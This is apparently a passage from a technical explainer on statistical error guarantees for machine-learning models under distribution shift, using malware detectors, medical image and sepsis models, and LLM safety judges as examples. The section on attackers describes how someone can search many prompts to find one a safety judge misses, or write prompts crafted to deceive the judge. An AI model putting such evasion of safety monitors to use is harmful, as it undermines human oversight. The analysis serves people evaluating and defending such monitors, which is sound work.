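*Moirae* (2026) reports a similar decline for another detector, CL-Malware, whose accuracy fell from 92.5% on apps from 2017 to 61.5% on apps from 2021. Moirae uses AI agents to examine how each app behaves and needs no training on old malware. Its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92%, but it missed almost a quarter of the malware from 2021.

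Regular retraining helps but doesn't stop the decline. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that retrains a malware detector every month on 400 newly labelled apps. The detector's F1 score, which is out of 100 and penalises both missed malware and false alarms, fell from 95.9 on apps from 2014 to 87.0 on those from 2016–2017 and 70.5 on later ones. The method chooses which apps to label, so these apps can't be used as a random test sample. Labelling another 400 randomly chosen apps each month would support a new monthly limit on the error rate, with an allowance of about 6 percentage points for chance.

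### Bounds that allow for shift

Some bounds add a term for the difference between the old distribution $D$ and the new one $D'$. The simplest is

$$L_{D'}(h)\ \le\ L_D(h)+\mathrm{TV}(D,D'),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $D$ and $D'$ give to any one event. "The model is wrong" is such an event, so its probability can't change by more than TV. With a 20% certificate and a distance of 0.1, the error at the new site is at most 30%.

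The distance is often too large to be useful. If a slight colour tint reveals which camera took a photograph, TV is 1, even if the tint does not affect the model. Shai Ben-David and colleagues therefore use a divergence that counts only differences the models under consideration can detect. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) concludes that worst-case bounds of this kind are intractable without strong assumptions about what is observable.

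The other approach is to reweight the sample. Each labelled case gets the weight $w=D'(x,y)/D(x,y)$, which is how many times as common such a case is at the new site as at the clinic. The weighted average error then estimates the error at the new site. Suppose 5% of the clinic's patients are ill, compared with 20% at a new hospital, and ill and healthy patients otherwise look the same at both. Each ill patient gets a weight of 4 and each healthy patient a weight of 0.84.

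The weights make the certificate looser. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that the allowance for sampling error grows in proportion to the largest weight. With 100 photographs and a largest weight of 4, the Hoeffding allowance rises from 12 to 49 percentage points. Capping the weights reduces the allowance but biases the estimate. Reweighting is impossible if the new site has cases that could never occur at the old one. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) states this condition for PAC-Bayes certificates.

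The deeper problem is that the shift partly concerns labels nobody has yet. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a PAC-Bayes bound by Pascal Germain and colleagues that adds terms for the shift. With two classes, the error rate of a Gibbs predictor splits into two parts:

$$L(Q)=\tfrac12\Pr[\text{two models drawn from } Q \text{ disagree}]+\Pr[\text{both are wrong}].$$

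The engineer can measure disagreement at the new hospital on unlabelled photographs. Suppose it rises from 10% to 14%, which adds 2 points to the error. The second part of the error, where models are wrong together, might have stayed at 5%, for a total error of 12%, or risen to 25%, for a total of 32%. The engineer can't distinguish these cases using unlabelled photographs, because models that are wrong together also agree. With enough labels from the new hospital, the engineer could test the model directly and wouldn't need a shift term.

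Malware data also show that the size of a shift is a poor guide to how much performance drops. Haque and colleagues found that app features generally differed more between years that were further apart, yet their detectors did better on apps from 2019–2022 than on those from 2018.

A certificate still applies when the earlier tasks differ from the present one, as when STEEL's candidates came from a different bird collection. The mismatch can raise the certified error bound, but the bound remains valid without a shift term because the sample and the future cases still come from the same distribution.

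### Attackers choose their inputs

Malware authors change their apps to get past detectors. Haque and colleagues give the example of SoumniBot, an Android trojan that obfuscates its manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. Apps designed to evade detectors are not independent draws from a fixed distribution.

The rise in missed malware doesn't by itself prove deliberate evasion. A detector that labels anything unfamiliar as harmless would also miss more malware each year while raising few false alarms. Kamol and colleagues found that the features of harmless apps changed more than those of malware, so ordinary changes in software probably account for some of the shift.

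An attacker can exploit even a low error rate. Suppose a safety judge misses 1% of harmful prompts. An attacker who tries 300 independently chosen prompts has a 95% chance of finding at least one that gets through. If they then send only that prompt, the judge's error rate on their traffic is 100%, even though 1% was correct for the original distribution.

A certifying sample can include attacks, as Lamb and colleagues do with Egida, but the certificate then covers future attacks only if they resemble those in the sample and are equally common. If 5% of the sample are attacks, the judge could miss 80% of them and still meet a 4% error limit. If attacks later make up half the traffic, the same miss rate could raise the error rate to 40%.

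A separate limit on the share of attacks missed would still hold if attacks became more or less common, but not if a new kind of attack appeared. The Egida attacks were aimed at the models that answer the prompts, and somebody who knows about the judge might write prompts that deceive it as well. A held-out set of the same attacks would not cover either case.

### Several photographs of one patient

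If the clinic's 100 photographs show both eyes of 50 patients, a patient with an unusual retina may cause two errors at once, so the standard formulas understate the effect of luck.

The engineer can correct this by counting patients instead of photographs. Each patient contributes one number, the fraction of their photographs that the model gets wrong. With 50 patients, the Hoeffding allowance is 17 percentage points, compared with 12 for 100 independent photographs. The PAC-Bayes bounds also work with fractions. The binomial tail bound works only when each result is either right or wrong, so to use it the engineer would have to pick one photograph per patient at random.

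Hospital data often contain such repeats. The 27,697 patients in the 2021 sepsis study had 38,455 hospital stays. The sepsis model also updates its prediction during a stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* distinguishes scoring each prediction from scoring each patient. If every prediction counts equally, patients with long stays have more influence on the result.

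Held-out testing can also underestimate the error on new patients. If a patient's left eye is in the training set and the right eye is in the test set, the model may benefit from having seen that patient. According to *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, researchers who work with heart recordings typically split their data by patient. Ignoring links between cases also made the pooled threshold for medical image questions too permissive.

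### When the model has already seen the sample

Like the prior, the pretrained parameters must not depend on the certifying sample. If the clinic's 100 labelled photographs had been in the pretraining data and the model had memorised them, it would get all of them right without adaptation, and its low certificate would be invalid.

Lamb and colleagues stress that the model must be independent of the sample but need not be independent of the distribution, so a model pretrained on a million other retinal photographs qualifies. A model that has seen the certifying photographs without their labels does not qualify, because the proof treats both photographs and labels as new, but this probably does less harm than seeing the labels too.

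The doubt about CLIP's undisclosed training data applies to nearly all published low-shot certificates, because they use public benchmarks that may have been in the pretraining data. Leaving the target task's model out of the merging pool doesn't change what CLIP was pretrained on. The language tasks that Kim and colleagues used appeared the year before Mistral-7B, so the questions could have been in its training text, though its high error rates suggest that it had not memorised most of the answers.

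A benchmark's own test set may not reveal that the certifying examples were in the pretraining data. If the test examples were in that data too, the model will do well on both sets. The measured test error will then be below the certificate and appear to confirm it, even though the error on new data could be higher than both.

Developers can also use a benchmark to choose which version of a model to release, even if they don't train on it. Lamb and colleagues describe their datasets as standard evaluation sets for the judges they adapt. If a developer had released whichever of 20 versions scored best on one of these datasets, a certificate computed from the same examples would need to account for that choice, which adds $\ln 20\approx 3$ nats.

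A held-out bound is less fragile in one respect, because only the test examples have to be new. If some of the clinic's training photographs had also been used in the earlier tasks that produced a list of adapters, a certificate computed from those photographs would be invalid, but a bound computed from separate, unused photographs would still hold. Phuntsho and colleagues include data leakage among the failure patterns in their review of adapted medical models, so this is a practical risk.

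### Groups that an average hides

If the overall error rate is at most $C$, the error rate in a group that makes up a share $g$ of patients can still be as high as $C/g$. The Vienna skin-lesion classifier, for example, classified most images correctly but missed more than half of the melanomas.

The engineer can compute a separate limit for each group, from either a test set or the training data, but each group has a smaller sample. If a fixed model is tested on 25 photographs from each of four age groups, the Hoeffding allowance is 30 percentage points per group, at 95% confidence that all four limits hold, compared with 12 points for the whole sample of 100. The engineer also has to name the groups beforehand, so the separate limits don't cover a group that nobody thought of.

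Separate error limits for healthy and ill patients protect against some kinds of shift. If a model errs on at most 10% of healthy patients and at most 30% of ill ones, its overall error is at most 30% at any hospital where healthy and ill patients each look the same as before, however many are ill. A change in the mix of patients may partly explain the sepsis results. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports worse performance at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions. This may be because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

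### Changes to the system

For a safety judge, the distribution depends on the language model whose answers it checks. Lamb and colleagues list what must stay the same after certification:

- the weights of the model that writes the answers,
- the decoding settings, such as how randomly it chooses words,
- the system prompt, the standing instructions it receives,
- the mix of prompts from users.

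A change to any of these requires a new certificate. Using the judge may itself change the mix of prompts, because people whose requests it blocks will rephrase them.

Recertifying an unchanged judge takes one pass over a labelled sample from the new distribution, and can require fewer labels than the original certificate. Because the adapter was fixed before the new sample existed, the engineer can use a test-set bound with no penalty for the adapter's 80 bits. With 100 new labelled examples, the Hoeffding allowance is 12 percentage points, whereas the compressed adapter's certificate added 18.5 points to a 15% training error with 792 examples.

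The new sample needs new prompts as well as new answers, because the adapter was trained on the old prompts. If the organisation collects new answers to the old prompts, it has to include the penalty for the 80 bits again.

### A thousand certificates at once

At $\delta=0.05$, an average of up to 50 in 1,000 certificates may be false, which matters most to someone who relies on many of them. The same is true of test-set bounds.

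Selective reporting makes this worse. Suppose a company sells a model with a true error rate of 6% to 1,000 clinics, and each tests it on 100 cases. A clinic that sees at most one error can certify an error rate below 5%, and about 15 clinics will do so by luck. If the company advertises only those 15 certificates, all the certificates it advertises are false.

With the union bound, all 1,000 certificates can hold together with 95% confidence, but this adds $\ln 1{,}000\approx 6.9$ nats to each penalty. The certified gap rises

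- from 12.2 to 22.3 percentage points for a fixed model tested on 100 examples,
- from 28.4 to 35.2 points for a choice among the 20,000 adapters of Rezk and colleagues with 80 examples,
- from 18.5 to 19.5 points for an 80-bit adapter with 792 examples and a 15% training error.

Each clinic would need 331 labelled examples instead of 100 to keep the allowance for the fixed model at 12.2 points. A regulator who wants every certificate in the country to be true needs this correction, but a clinic that only wants to know about its own model doesn't.

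The same correction applies to a clinic that recertifies its model every month on 100 new photographs. For all 60 certificates over five years to hold at once with 95% confidence, the monthly allowance must be 19 points instead of 12. If the clinic doesn't know how long it will continue, it can give month $t$ the share $\delta/(t(t+1))$, since these shares never add up to more than $\delta$. The allowance then grows from 14 points in the first month to 24 in the sixtieth.
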